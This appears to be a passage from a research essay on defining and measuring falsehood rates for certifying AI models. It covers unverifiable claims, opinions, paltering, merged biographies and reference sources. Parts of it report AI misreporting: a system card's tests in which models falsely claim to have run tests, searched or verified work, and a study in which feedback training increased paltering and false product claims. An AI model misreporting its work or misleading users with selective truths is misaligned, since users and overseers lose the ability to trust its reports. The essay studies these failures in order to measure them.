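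Vague answers need the same attention as hedged ones. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "sometime in autumn", which is less likely to be false because it claims less. In AA-Omniscience, a question about the energy content of coal coke has the answer 24.8, and a model that replies "25" is graded "partly correct". That reply doesn't count as an error but stays in the denominator of the hallucination rate, so rounding can lower the rate. An auditor of open-ended answers should count a vague claim as true if it is true, and use a measure of informativeness to show what the answer left out.

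### Experiments that could settle the rule

The right weight for a hedged falsehood depends mostly on what readers do with it. Researchers could measure this by adapting the planted-error experiment suggested earlier for severity, stating the same error plainly to some people and hedging it for others with "probably", "possibly" or a percentage. If 80% of people acted on the plain error and 76% on the hedged one, ignoring the hedge would be close to right. If only 40% acted on the hedged error, the evidence would support counting it as half a falsehood. If people's willingness to act closely followed the stated probability, there would be a strong case for scoring calibration.

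The experiment would need to repeat the hedges over many answers, because people may learn to ignore a word they see in every sentence. Researchers could also train copies of one model under each of the four rules and compare how often they hedge, whether the hedged claims are less accurate, and how well people make decisions using each copy's answers. If the copy trained for calibration hedged selectively and its users made the best decisions, the calibration score should replace the full count of hedged errors in the main rate.

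A similar test could show how much abstentions harm users by tracking what people do after a model declines to answer. If they usually find the answer in a reliable source, a high abstention rate is a modest inconvenience. But if they usually guess, or try less cautious models until one answers, a certifier would have reason to limit abstentions as well as errors.

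## What to do with unverifiable claims, opinions and value judgements

Graders can't verify some claims, and the falsehood rate depends on how they count them. Suppose a response contains ten claims. The grader finds sources that support six and contradict one, but finds nothing either way about the other three. The falsehood rate is 10% if those three stay in the denominator but don't count as errors, 14% if the grader drops them, and 40% if the grader counts them as errors.

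Each figure rests on an assumption about those three claims. Suppose a response makes $n$ claims. The grader finds $k$ of them false and can't settle $u$, and a share $q$ of the unsettled ones are in fact false. The true rate is then

$$R=\frac{k+qu}{n}.$$

Keeping the unsettled claims in the denominator without counting them as errors assumes they are all true ($q=0$), and counting them as errors assumes they are all false ($q=1$). Dropping them gives the same result as assuming they are false as often as the claims the grader could check, here one in seven. That is the most natural of the three assumptions, but it may understate the falsehood rate, because models make more mistakes on obscure subjects, where sources are also scarcer.

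The choice of how to count unverifiable claims matters most on obscure subjects. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) audited 20,092 claims from an encyclopedia that language models wrote from memory. As the articles moved further from the starting subjects, the share of true claims fell from 94.0% to 56.0%, while the share of false claims stayed under 2%. In the articles furthest from those subjects, at least 42% of claims were therefore unverifiable. The falsehood rate for these articles is under 2% if unverifiable claims count as not false, under 3.5% if they are excluded, and about 44% if they count as false. The paper attributes the fall in true claims to a lack of outside evidence, not to the models asserting more falsehoods. The figures are equally consistent with the models having invented many of the unverifiable claims.

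### Seven kinds of statement

The formula applies only to claims that are true or false, and several kinds of statement are neither. These examples could all come from conversations about Marie Curie:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| No available source settles it | "Curie skipped breakfast on the day she won her first Nobel Prize." |
| Too vague to check | "Curie was fairly well known by 1900." |
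| Prediction | "A film about Curie will win an Oscar by 2035." |
| Opinion with a factual premise | "The University of Paris was wrong never to make Curie a professor." |
| Pure value judgement | "Curie's courage matters more than her discoveries." |
| Fiction or role-play | "'I shall find radium by Friday,' Marie told the cat." |
| The model's own actions | "I checked these dates on the Nobel Prize website." |

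The claim about breakfast is true or false, though probably no surviving record shows which. The claim about Curie's fame would become checkable if the auditor fixed a meaning for "fairly well known", and the prediction will become checkable with time. The opinion about the university contains an error that anyone can look up, since the university did make her a professor. The value judgement has no fact to check, and the story isn't a claim about the real Curie. The claim about the website is a statement of fact, but the evidence for it is in the system's logs, not in any public source.

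Graders can also mistake missing evidence for contrary evidence. *LLMpedia* (2026), an earlier paper on machine-written encyclopedias, instructs its grader to mark a claim "refuted" only when the evidence positively contradicts it, for example by giving a different founding date, and "insufficient" when the evidence doesn't mention the matter. According to the paper, a grader without this rule inflates the rate of false claims. The rule suits thin sources better than thorough ones. If a detailed biography lists all of Curie's prizes and doesn't include the Nobel Peace Prize, that is good evidence that she never won it.

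### VeriScore's filter

One approach is to remove uncheckable statements before checking the rest. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) does this because FActScore and SAFE break everything in a response into claims. In the paper's tests, SAFE's method extracted "I am 1000% better" and "My grandpa assembled a TV". No web search can confirm either one, so both would count against the model.

VeriScore extracts only claims that describe a single event or state, with the details that identify it. It skips advice, fiction and subjective opinions. The extraction model reads each sentence along with up to three sentences before it and one after for context.

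The number of verifiable claims in a response depends on the kind of text. In GPT-4's responses, Song and colleagues found 2.31 verifiable claims per sentence in continuations of non-fiction books, 2.08 in biographies, 0.92 in everyday chatbot conversations and 0.03 in creative writing. The creative responses averaged 34 sentences, so each contained about one verifiable claim on average. An auditor who includes many requests for stories will therefore get a low response-level falsehood rate that is a poor measure of the model's accuracy.

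Three annotators compared lists of claims from the two methods and preferred SAFE's in 26 of 360 judgements. The test was a little unfair to SAFE because the researchers left out its relevance check to save time and money. They object that this check also discards verifiable claims, and *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) makes the same criticism.

Even claims that passed VeriScore's filter often couldn't be settled. Annotators compared 320 of them with search results and found 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and about 42% inconclusive. Some were too general, such as one about an unnamed systematic review. In others, the search results confirmed the parts of a claim but not the connection between them. Because contradictions were so rare, Song and colleagues merged them with the inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" category. A falsehood rate for these claims could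 be 2.8%, 4.9% or 45%, depending on whether the auditor counts the inconclusive claims as not false, excludes them or counts them as false.

VeriScore therefore leaves opinions out of the count but treats a factual-sounding claim as an error if the search can't settle it. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) does the same, because it divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims VeriScore returns. In the ten-claim response, the error rate would be 14% if the filter removed the three unverifiable claims and 40% if it kept them.

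### FactBench's "undecidable" label

*FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) keeps unsettled claims separate. Its pipeline sorts the parts of a response by type and checks only those it labels as facts or as possibly subjective claims. It refines its web searches over several rounds, then marks each claim supported, unsupported or undecidable. The claim that the difference in memory bandwidth between two graphics cards is "relatively small" needs more context, because a checker must know both bandwidths and what counts as small.

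To find prompts that cause trouble, they gave each response a hallucination score:

$$H=\frac{U+0.5\,D}{\sqrt{V}},$$

where $U$ is the number of unsupported claims, $D$ the number of undecidable ones and $V$ the number checked. If the three unsettled claims in the ten-claim response were undecidable, it would score 0.79. A response four times as long with the same mix would score 1.58, so $H$ isn't the share of claims that are false. Dividing by $V$ itself would give 25% for both responses, which amounts to assuming that half of the undecidable claims are false.

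To compare models, however, the researchers used the share of claims that were supported, which an undecidable claim lowers as much as an unsupported one. On the hardest prompts, Llama 3.1 405B scored 68.6% and the smaller Llama 3.1 70B scored 70.1%. The larger model scored lower, even though it had a lower proportion of unsupported claims, because it had the highest proportion of undecidable ones. This was mainly because it used more adjectives such as "solid" and "well-known". Subtracting its score from 100% to get a falsehood rate would count some of those adjectives as falsehoods.

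Liu and Wang reused FactBench's written test of whether a claim is verifiable. Under this test, a claim that mentions "the war" is unverifiable unless it specifies which war. A claim that something is "more suitable" can count as verifiable if economic, physical or scientific facts could settle it. Claims of the form "if X happened, Y would follow" also count as verifiable, although often no source could settle them. For example, "If Curie had stayed in Warsaw, she would never have studied radioactivity" would count.

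### Opinions that state facts

Filters that remove opinions can also remove false statements. *AFaCTA* (Ni, Shi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "I believe Hydroxychloroquine cures COVID." Some earlier datasets excluded every opinion, so they would have left out this claim because of the words "I believe." AFaCTA counts a statement as a factual claim if it explicitly presents a verifiable fact, even when part of the statement is subjective. A fact is verifiable if it is specific enough to guide a search for evidence. "MIT is one of the best universities in the world" qualifies because a checker can consult rankings, while "MIT is a good university" is less verifiable.

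They also separate whether a claim is verifiable from whether it is worth checking. People disagree about what deserves checking, often along political lines, and measuring a falsehood rate doesn't require that judgement. An auditor who wants important errors to count more can use severity weights instead.

AFaCTA has a language model decide in three ways whether a sentence contains a factual claim: directly, by separating facts from opinions, and by arguing both sides. GPT-4's three methods all agreed on 49% of sentences from political speeches. Where they agreed, its labels were 98.5% accurate, compared with an average of 94.9% for two human experts. On the remaining sentences, GPT-4 was 74.6% accurate and the experts were 90.8% accurate. An auditor could use the model's labels where the three methods agree and pay people to label the rest.

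People disagree about these questions too. The table gives their agreement as kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Study | What annotators judged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Which of two lists has fewer unverifiable claims | 0.77 |
| Song and colleagues | Whether given search results support a claim, contradict it or do neither | 0.73 |
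| Ni and colleagues | Whether a sentence from a political speech contains a factual claim | 0.69 |
| Ni and colleagues | The same question for tweets about COVID-19 | 0.58 |
| Fatahi Bayat and colleagues | Whether web evidence supports a claim | 0.57 |
| Fatahi Bayat and colleagues | Whether a claim is verifiable and makes sense alone | 0.53 |

The figures come from different texts and tasks, so small differences between them mean little. But in FactBench, annotators had about as much trouble agreeing on whether a claim was checkable as on whether it was supported, so an auditor who excludes uncheckable claims still has to make a disputed judgement. FactBench also gave annotators a single label for claims that the evidence refuted and claims it couldn't settle, so it doesn't show how well people can tell the two apart.

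### The test in *Milkovich*

Courts have long had to decide when an opinion asserts a fact. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a newspaper column that said a high-school wrestling coach had lied under oath about a brawl at a match. The newspaper argued that the Constitution protected the column as opinion, but the Court refused to create a separate protection for opinion. It reasoned that "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" implies that the speaker knows facts showing that Jones lied, and can damage his reputation as much as "Jones is a liar".

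Under the Court's test, a speaker can be liable for an opinion on a matter of public concern if it implies a fact that evidence could prove false and a reasonable reader would take it as stating actual facts. (A plaintiff must also show fault.) The column met that test because anyone could compare the coach's testimony at two hearings. The Court said that a speaker would not be liable for saying that a mayor "shows his abysmal ignorance" by accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin. The Court also protects obvious exaggeration, such as calling a developer's hard bargaining "blackmail".

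An auditor could apply the same test to a chatbot. The opinion about the University of Paris implies that Curie never became a professor there, which is false, so the auditor would count that premise as an error but would not count the opinion about her courage, because it implies nothing that evidence could refute.

The test also helps with advice, which VeriScore skips. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a pilot study of questions that the information given to a model only partly covers, treats advice as a claim only if it states a fact. Read literally, that rule would exempt "Give the child 20 ml every two hours", because an instruction is neither true nor false. But a parent would reasonably take it to mean the dose is safe. A rate that left out such instructions would miss some of the most dangerous errors a model can make.

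Reasonable readers can differ about what a statement implies. The Ohio Supreme Court treated the statements in the same column as factual in 1984 and as opinion in 1986. Justice Brennan, dissenting from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision, agreed that courts should look for implied facts, but he thought the columnist had repeatedly signalled that he was only guessing what the coach had said in court. An auditor should therefore publish examples of borderline opinions with the verdict on each, as annotation guidelines usually do.

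### Claims about the model's own work

AI agents increasingly finish a task by telling the user what they did. "I ran the tests and they all passed" is a factual claim, and a user who believes it may release broken software. A complete log of the commands the agent ran would usually show whether the claim was true, but a standard grader would call it unverifiable because a web search can't confirm it. The claim might not even reach the grader, since FactBench's pipeline sets aside statements about a model's capabilities and VeriScore's annotators objected to extracting personal experiences.

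The GPT-6 Astra system card reports tests for such claims under alignment, separately from the response-level hallucination rate. In one test, OpenAI gave models coding tasks and measured how often their final reports were misleading, including by falsely stating that the model had completed an action, had access to a tool, had verified its work or was still working in the background. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol misled in these ways four times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out the instructions its products use to discourage it, so the rates don't describe ordinary use.

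The other test gives the model a task that would normally need a web search, but the search tool doesn't work. The model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge the problem. On a later version of the test, Sol failed 77.8% of the time and Astra 1.6%. These failure rates are not falsehood rates either, since a model can fail just by not mentioning the problem. An auditor would count a false claim only if the model said or implied that it had searched.

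For a falsehood rate, the auditor should extract every statement about completed work and compare it with the logs. If the developer withholds the logs, it is fair to count the claims as errors, because the developer controls the evidence. Some claims can't be checked even with the logs, which can show that an agent opened a file but not whether it "reviewed the file carefully".

### Whether to exclude what nobody can check

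The case for exclusion is strongest for values. An auditor who marked "The tax cut was unfair" as false would be making a political judgement, and a developer who wanted the certificate would have to train the model to share the auditor's politics. Exclusion also protects good explanations. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, a response compares betacyanin, a plant pigment, to a superhero's cape. The comparison may help a child learn, although no source will support it. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that treating examples and hypotheticals as verifiable can penalise models unfairly. The extraction prompt in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) excludes judgements, evaluations and opinions.

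Excluded statements should leave the denominator as well as the error count, or a developer could pad answers with opinions.

The case against excluding unverifiable claims is that a model can then lower its falsehood rate by making false claims too vague to check. Suppose a model makes 100 factual claims. The grader can check 80 of them and finds eight false, so the rate is 10% if the other 20 are excluded. The developer then trains the model to make those eight claims vaguer, for example by replacing the name of a nonexistent study with "research shows". The grader can now check only 72 claims, all of them true, and the rate falls to zero, though the user is hardly better informed. If unverifiable claims counted as errors, the rate would be 28% before and after the change.

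Counting every unsettled claim as an error can also penalize true ones. A model that accurately described a little-known village would score worse than one that repeated Wikipedia, and developers might train their models to avoid subjects that search engines cover badly. The Supreme Court accepted the opposite risk when it required people who sue the media over speech of public concern to prove that the speech was false. It knew that some false statements would escape liability because nobody could disprove them, but it feared that the threat of liability would otherwise deter true speech. A certifier has less reason to give developers the benefit of the doubt, because denying a certificate doesn't punish anyone for speaking and buyers may rely on the result.

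The kinds of statement therefore need different rules:

- Leave pure value judgements and fiction out of both the error count and the denominator.
- Count the factual premise of an opinion or a piece of advice.
- Leave predictions out until the outcome is known, and score any stated probability for calibration.
- Check claims about the model's own work against its logs.
- For factual claims that remain unsettled, including vague ones, publish their number and the range of possible rates.

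For the ten-claim response, if all three unsettled claims are factual, that range is 10% to 40%. The 14% figure can appear beside it, labelled as covering only the claims the grader could settle. A model is certain to meet a 1% limit only if its false and unsettled claims together make up less than 1% of all its claims. Few models would meet that condition with today's graders, so most certificates would have to depend on an estimate of $q$.

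### What would settle the rule

Researchers could estimate $q$ by giving a random sample of unsettled claims to specialists with more time and better sources, such as local archives or the people the claims describe. At the far end of the LLMPEDIA audit, with 2% of claims false and 42% unverifiable, the falsehood rate would be about 4% if specialists found 5% of the unverifiable claims false, and 23% if they found half of them false. Dropping the unverifiable claims would be reasonable in the first case but badly misleading in the second. Researchers would need to repeat this for several models, because $q$ could be higher for a model that often produces made-up claims than for one that produces many obscure but true ones.

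A training experiment could show whether excluding unsettled claims from the falsehood rate encourages vague answers. Researchers would train one copy of a model to lower its rate with those claims excluded, and another with them counted as errors. If the first copy became vaguer and specialists found more of its unsettled claims false, certifiers would need to limit the share of claims that are unsettled. If the second copy stopped giving accurate answers about obscure subjects, that limit should be loose.

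For opinions and advice, researchers could show statements to ordinary users and ask what facts they would take from each one. High agreement would let auditors apply the *Milkovich* test with confidence. If users often disagreed, auditors would be safer counting only the premises the model states outright, except in advice on matters such as drug doses, where a missed error could seriously hurt someone.

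## Partial truths and true statements that mislead

A response can mislead people without making a false claim. Suppose a user asks whether Marie Curie was a member of the French Academy of Sciences, and a model replies, "The Academy considered her for membership in 1911, the year she won her second Nobel Prize." The claims in this reply are all true, so a grader who checks them one by one will find no error. But many readers will conclude that she got in, when the Academy rejected her and she never became a member.

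### Narrow and broad truthfulness

Evans and colleagues call a system narrowly truthful if it avoids stating falsehoods. A broadly truthful system must also avoid misleading people with true statements, be clear and informative, and be open about the limits of its knowledge. The reply about the Academy is only narrowly truthful.

Evans and colleagues want AI systems to be broadly truthful, but they propose a standard only for narrow truthfulness because the broad notion is too vague to enforce. Developers wouldn't know exactly what a broad standard required, evaluators would struggle to recognise violations, and institutions would find it hard to apply the standard openly and fairly. Under a narrow standard, evaluators can ignore why a system made a statement and how a particular listener reacted to it. They also almost never have to decide what else the system should have said, since it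 can usually stay silent. Evans and colleagues expect a narrow standard to prevent much of the harm from the least truthful systems, and they leave room for more complex standards later.

### Asking the model whether it misled

Evans and colleagues address this gap with truthfulness amplification, in which the user questions the model about its own answer. The user might ask, "Would a knowledgeable third party think that you have been misleading?" or "Would I change my mind if I researched this for a day?" The reply is also a claim, so the narrow standard applies to it. A model that had given the answer about the Academy would have to admit that the answer was misleading, refuse to say, or state a falsehood. They imagine an independent firm that publishes its rulings on misleading answers, so that a question about how the firm would rule has a clear answer.

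Amplification fails when the user has no reason to ask a follow-up question. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. In the first experiment, they used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards and told it to argue either for or against the theory. People rated its arguments more highly when it argued for the theory (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 when it argued against it), and their trust in AI rose more. So the users who most need to ask a follow-up question may be the least likely to think of it.

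The method requires a conversation, so someone who reads a model's answer in a colleague's email can't use it to question the model. The model must also have enough information to predict what the third party would say. A model that hasn't identified what it left out may reply that its answer was fair. Questions about motive, such as "Did you select that statement to convince me of anything?", are even harder to use because nobody can yet reliably verify the reply by inspecting the model.

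An auditor can ask the follow-up question after every test answer and compare the model's replies with an independent panel's verdicts. This gives a useful measure of how often the model would admit that an answer was misleading if asked, but it doesn't show how often ordinary users form false beliefs.

### Partial truths and ambiguous statements

A statement can also be partly false. In "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes in Physics", the number of prizes is right but one of the subjects is wrong. An auditor can split the statement into two claims, that she won two Nobel Prizes and that both were in physics, and count only the second as false. Splitting doesn't help with "Curie died at about 60", because she died at 66 and the sentence has no separate false part.

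A graded scale can handle both sentences. PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, uses six ratings: True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False and Pants on Fire. To turn the ratings into a falsehood rate, an auditor has to choose which ones count as false. If 90 of 100 statements are True, five Mostly True, three Half True and two False, the rate is 2%, 5% or 10%, depending on the cutoff.

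PolitiFact's scale also measures more than whether the words are true, since a statement can be rated lower for leaving out important details or taking something out of context. One statement can be rated Half True because it contains a mistake, and another because of what it omits. A certificate based on this scale would partly measure broad truthfulness, perhaps without the buyer knowing.

The third method is Evans and colleagues' accuracy score, which runs from 0 to 1. Costello and colleagues did something similar when they had a model with web access rate claims from 0 to 100. They counted a claim as false if it scored below 40. In one set of conversations, 5.9% of claims were false by this rule, but the average score was 85.6, which is 14.4 points short of full accuracy. An auditor who reported the average shortfall would publish a figure more than twice as high as one who counted false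 claims. (The exponent in the severity formula would shrink the contribution of small inaccuracies.)

Splitting answers into separate claims is the best starting point for a certificate, because other people can check each verdict. Before seeing the answers, the auditor can set a tolerance for approximate claims, such as five years for "about 60". Accuracy scores are harder to apply consistently, so they suit developers better than certifiers.

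Some sentences are true on one reading and false on another. Evans and colleagues give the example "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world". Everest is the tallest mountain above sea level, but it doesn't have the largest volume. They suggest scoring each reading separately and weighting it by how likely a listener is to take it. If reading $i$ has probability $p_i$ and accuracy $s_i$, the sentence scores

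$$\sum_i p_i\,s_i.$$

If 90% of listeners think of height and 10% think of volume, the sentence scores $0.9\times1+0.1\times0=0.9$. In a conversation about the volumes of volcanoes, the proportions might reverse, and the same sentence would score 0.1.

An auditor could estimate the weights by asking people what they took the sentence to mean. Evans and colleagues instead suggest, in a footnote, asking listeners which meaning the AI system would claim if asked to clarify. The answers to these questions can differ, because listeners who think a system is evasive may expect it to claim whichever reading makes it right, even if they first understood the sentence another way. Their first understanding is the better basis for a falsehood rate, since it determines what they believe.

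### True claims that add up to a false passage

Claim-by-claim checking can also miss statements that are plainly false. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) had Llama-2-13b-chat write a biography of Dick Hanley from retrieved Wikipedia passages. Wikipedia has pages for two men of that name, a swimmer and an American football figure. The model described one person with the swimmer's birth in 1936 and the other man's death in 1970. Wikipedia supports each claim for one of the two men, so the biography's FActScore was 100%.

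Their corrected metric, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would think are about the same person. It finds the Wikipedia page that best fits each group and checks every claim in the group against only that page, so two pages can no longer jointly support a merged biography. In another example, the score for a biography of John Hemming that combined facts about three men fell from 100% to 71%.

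Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that several people share. Human annotators then scored 100 biographies from each of three models. The table shows the share of claims that Wikipedia did not support.

| Model | Checked separately (FActScore) | Checked against one person's page (D-FActScore) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.7% | 7.9% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 5.2% | 21.6% |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 8.1% | 16.8% |

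Llama did better than Tulu by the first measure and worse by the second. Chiang and Lee found that Llama was good at copying sentences from its sources, which kept the individual claims accurate, but that Tulu was better at telling people with the same name apart. The error from merging people can be large enough to change a ranking, but the figures don't show how often current models make it, because the models tested are old and the researchers chose names that are easy to confuse. An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the three models in the same order but was more lenient, with a rate of 13.6% for Llama.

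The order of events can be false too. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test called MontageLie from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events. The researchers shuffled the events to varying degrees, then had the model write a new story that presented them as happening in the shuffled order. In one example, Mike is violent before Amy leaves him. The rearranged version puts Amy's outing with another man before the violence, so she seems to have provoked it.

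Zheng and colleagues measured how often each method gave a randomly chosen true summary a higher score than a rearranged one. Guessing would achieve 50%, and FActScore achieved 50.5%. GPT-4o-mini, asked to judge the whole text at once, achieved 64.2%, the best result of any existing method. All the language models tested were fairly small, and stronger ones might do better.

Their own method, DoveScore, separates events from descriptions and checks whether the events are in the right order. If $S_E$ is the share of events that the source supports, $S_D$ the share of descriptions it supports, $S_O$ the share of pairs of supported events in the right order, and $\alpha$ the proportion of claims that are events, then

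$$\text{DoveScore}=\alpha\,S_E\,S_O+(1-\alpha)\,S_D.$$

If a story has five events and five descriptions, all of which the source supports, but one of the ten pairs of events is in the wrong order, $S_O$ is 0.9 and the story scores 95%. The penalty is the same whether the reversal changes who was to blame or only puts breakfast before a shower. DoveScore achieved 65.3% on the test, far better than FActScore but barely better than asking GPT-4o-mini about the whole text, and only 57.9% on the most subtly rearranged stories.

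Merged biographies and rearranged stories belong in a narrow falsehood rate because they contain false claims, such as that one man was born in 1936 and died in 1970, or that one event followed another. The decomposer loses these claims when it splits the text. It also loses false causal claims. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence that joins two true facts with a false "because", claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain.

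The remedy is to extract the relations between claims as separate claims, but only those that the text states or clearly signals. Twenty claims form 190 pairs, most of which have no meaningful connection. Adding relations also changes a claim-level rate. If a biography contains one false relation and 15 true ones, counting them all adds one error to the numerator and 16 claims to the denominator.

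### Misleading by selection

The reply about the French Academy is different, because no relation in it is false. Researchers call this paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues studied it in human negotiations in *Artful Paltering* (2017). Many negotiators preferred it to lying outright, and people who paltered tended to defend themselves by pointing out that their statements were true. The people they had misled cared more about the false impression, and judged paltering especially harshly when it answered a direct question, as most chatbot answers do.

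In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether training for user satisfaction makes models mislead people with true statements (palter). They used 1,200 simulated shopping conversations in which the assistant knew the products' features but the customer could see only the prices. They compared small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Another model, o3-mini, labelled the responses.

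In one conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before the training, the model correctly recommended option C, at $302. Afterwards, it recommended option B, at $268, as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement", although the product data didn't specify B's filter. It also called C "a great option" but didn't mention that C definitely had the filter.

Paltering rose by 57.8% in the shopping conversations and by 7.9% on a broader set of 2,400 scenarios. Liang and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of misleading language reduced the value of users' purchases, with the other kinds held constant. The loss associated with paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, while the loss associated with unverified claims stayed about the same (0.58 before and 0.53 after). These estimates come from a regression, so other differences between the conversations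 could explain part of the loss.

A narrow rate would still have caught much of the deterioration. When the product lacked the feature the customer wanted, the larger Llama model falsely said or implied that the product had it in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% afterwards. Misleading true statements also increased in this case, so the study gives no reason to think that models use them in place of false ones.

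In a later experiment, Costello and colleagues came closer to testing what happens when a model must be truthful. They told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Participants rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In fact-checking, 91% of the theories were classed as false.

| Instructions to GPT-4o | Share of claims that were false | Average change in belief |
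|---|---|---|
| Argue for the theory, lying allowed | 22.8% | +11.9 |
| Argue for the theory, accurate arguments only | 5.9% | +4.6 |
| Argue against the theory, lying allowed | 4.5% | −12.9 |
| Argue against the theory, accurate arguments only | 4.0% | −11.0 |

The two middle rows have similar falsehood rates, 5.9% and 4.5%, but belief moved in opposite directions. A buyer who saw only those rates could not tell that one system was making people's beliefs less accurate and the other was correcting them. The instruction to be accurate cut the increase in belief by more than half. Some of the remaining increase may come from the remaining false claims, since the model still made roughly 0.7 on average among the 12 or so checkable claims in each conversation. Comparing conversations with and without false claims would give a better idea of how much true statements contributed.

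Omissions can mislead even without an attempt to persuade. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a study of news previews, reports that missing background was by far the most common reason previews misled. The misleading previews left out conditions that would have changed how a reader understood the subject, but they rarely changed the subject itself. Similarly, a model might describe a drug trial's success without saying that the trial included only healthy adults.

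### Whether the rate should include misleading answers

The best argument for counting misleading answers is that buyers want to know whether they can trust what an answer leads them to believe. A shopper who buys the wrong vacuum cleaner has the same problem whether the assistant lied about the filter or steered the conversation away from it. A certificate that counts only false statements also gives developers no reason to fix misleading answers. A developer with a commercial incentive to make sales can remove the false sentences and keep the rest of the sales pitch.

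The US Federal Trade Commission judges an advertisement by its net impression on reasonable consumers, so an advertisement can be deceptive even if every sentence in it is true. In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), a federal appeals court ruled against companies that had mailed people small cheques, usually for $3.50. Fine print on the back stated that cashing the cheque would sign the recipient up for a monthly internet service. The court held that the mailing as a whole was deceptive even though the fine print was truthful.

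The main argument against counting misleading true statements is that graders don't agree about what is misleading. In the study by Liang and colleagues, ten people judged each of 30 responses for paltering. Their agreement was only 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The o3-mini grader matched the majority verdict 70% of the time. A developer who narrowly missed a certificate based on such verdicts could reasonably demand new graders, and might pass with them.

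Agreement may be this low partly because the researchers showed people only the user's question and the model's answer, so the graders often couldn't know what the model had left out. The definition of paltering also required them to judge whether a response was *strategically* selective, which depends on intent. When Liang and colleagues showed other people the o3-mini grader's reasoning, 92% of individual judgements agreed with it. That figure is probably too high, because people tend to accept an explanation they have just read. Graders who saw the missing facts and didn't have to judge intent might agree more than the first group did.

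Every answer leaves something out, so a loose rule on omissions would penalise ordinary summaries. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) sorts omissions in news into eight types, including missing viewpoints and missing comparisons, and finds that oversimplifying complex issues was more common in real news than in fake news. A developer who feared losing marks for any omission would make the model add every caveat and viewpoint it could. Deciding which viewpoints an answer must include would also draw the certifier into political disputes.

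The Federal Trade Commission's example is weaker support than it appears. The Commission rules on one advertisement at a time, both sides can present evidence, and the advertiser can appeal, whereas a certifier has to judge thousands of answers quickly and report a percentage. If graders wrongly called 5% of fair answers misleading, a model that never misled anyone would score 5% and fail a 1% limit.

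Verdicts might be more reliable if the auditor asked a narrower question, whether the missing fact would change the reader's answer to the question they had asked. The Academy did consider Curie in 1911, but adding that it rejected her would change the reader's answer from "yes, she was a member" to "no". The grader would have to write down the false belief and the fact that corrects it, so that the developer could challenge either one. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) argues instead that missing context matters for fact-checking only if adding it would change a claim's verdict from true to false, or the reverse. That rule is easy to apply but misses paltering, because the statement that the Academy considered Curie remains true after someone adds that it rejected her.

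*RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public messages, finds that language models can often work out how readers are likely to interpret a message. They are much less reliable at identifying how it misleads, particularly when it does so by leaving something out. A model grading an answer would therefore need the evidence it omits as well as the answer itself.

On present evidence, a certifier should keep misleading true statements out of the main falsehood rate and separately publish the share of responses that mislead. The response is the right unit for that share because the false impression usually comes from the whole answer. False relations between claims should stay in the main rate, since graders can check them against a source as they would any other claim.

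### Asking readers what they believe

A reader-belief test could show whether that separation is justified. Before seeing any answers, people who know the subject would write factual questions that matter to the user's request, such as "Was Curie a member of the French Academy of Sciences?" or "Which of these vacuum cleaners definitely has a HEPA filter?" Researchers would then show the model's answer to one of two groups of readers and ask both groups the questions.

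Suppose 50% of the people who saw no answer think Curie was a member, and 80% of those who read the model's reply do. The reply has added 30 percentage points of false belief. A reply of "I don't know" would leave the figure at about 50%, so it wouldn't count as misleading, although it wouldn't help either. A third group could read an expert's complete answer. If 5% of that group still got the question wrong, the certifier could attribute that share of mistakes to careless reading.

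Costello and colleagues already did the central part of this test when they measured the same people's beliefs before and after a conversation. One advantage of using separate groups for a certificate is that readers wouldn't see the question in advance and look for the answer. The Federal Trade Commission also accepts consumer surveys as evidence when an advertisement's implied message is unclear.

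Testing every answer would be expensive, since 1,000 answers with 50 readers each would require 50,000 readings, plus the comparison groups. Researchers could start with a few hundred answers in which graders had found no false claims. If those answers almost never increased false beliefs, the narrow rate would be enough for most buyers. If they often did, the certifier would need to count misleading answers, and researchers could use the same data to test whether graders' verdicts predicted the readers' mistakes. Graders who predicted them well could replace most of the readers, and the objection that their verdicts are contestable would be much weaker.

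## Which standard of truth the claims are checked against

A falsehood rate depends on the source that claims are checked against. Min and colleagues built this into FActScore. They argue that the truth of a statement should depend on a source that the score's users trust, so the metric records whether Wikipedia supports a claim, not whether the claim is true in some absolute sense. Every published rate depends on a source in the same way, even if the publisher doesn't name it.

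Suppose a user asks a model to summarize an article that wrongly says Marie Curie died in 1936. If the summary repeats that date, a grader who checks it against the article counts no error, but a grader who checks it against other sources counts one. If the summary corrects the date to 1934, only the first grader counts an error.

| Standard | What a "false" verdict means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
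| Supplied document | The claim departs from the document | The document may be wrong |
| Reference answer | The response conflicts with a short answer written in advance, or adds to it | True details may count as errors |
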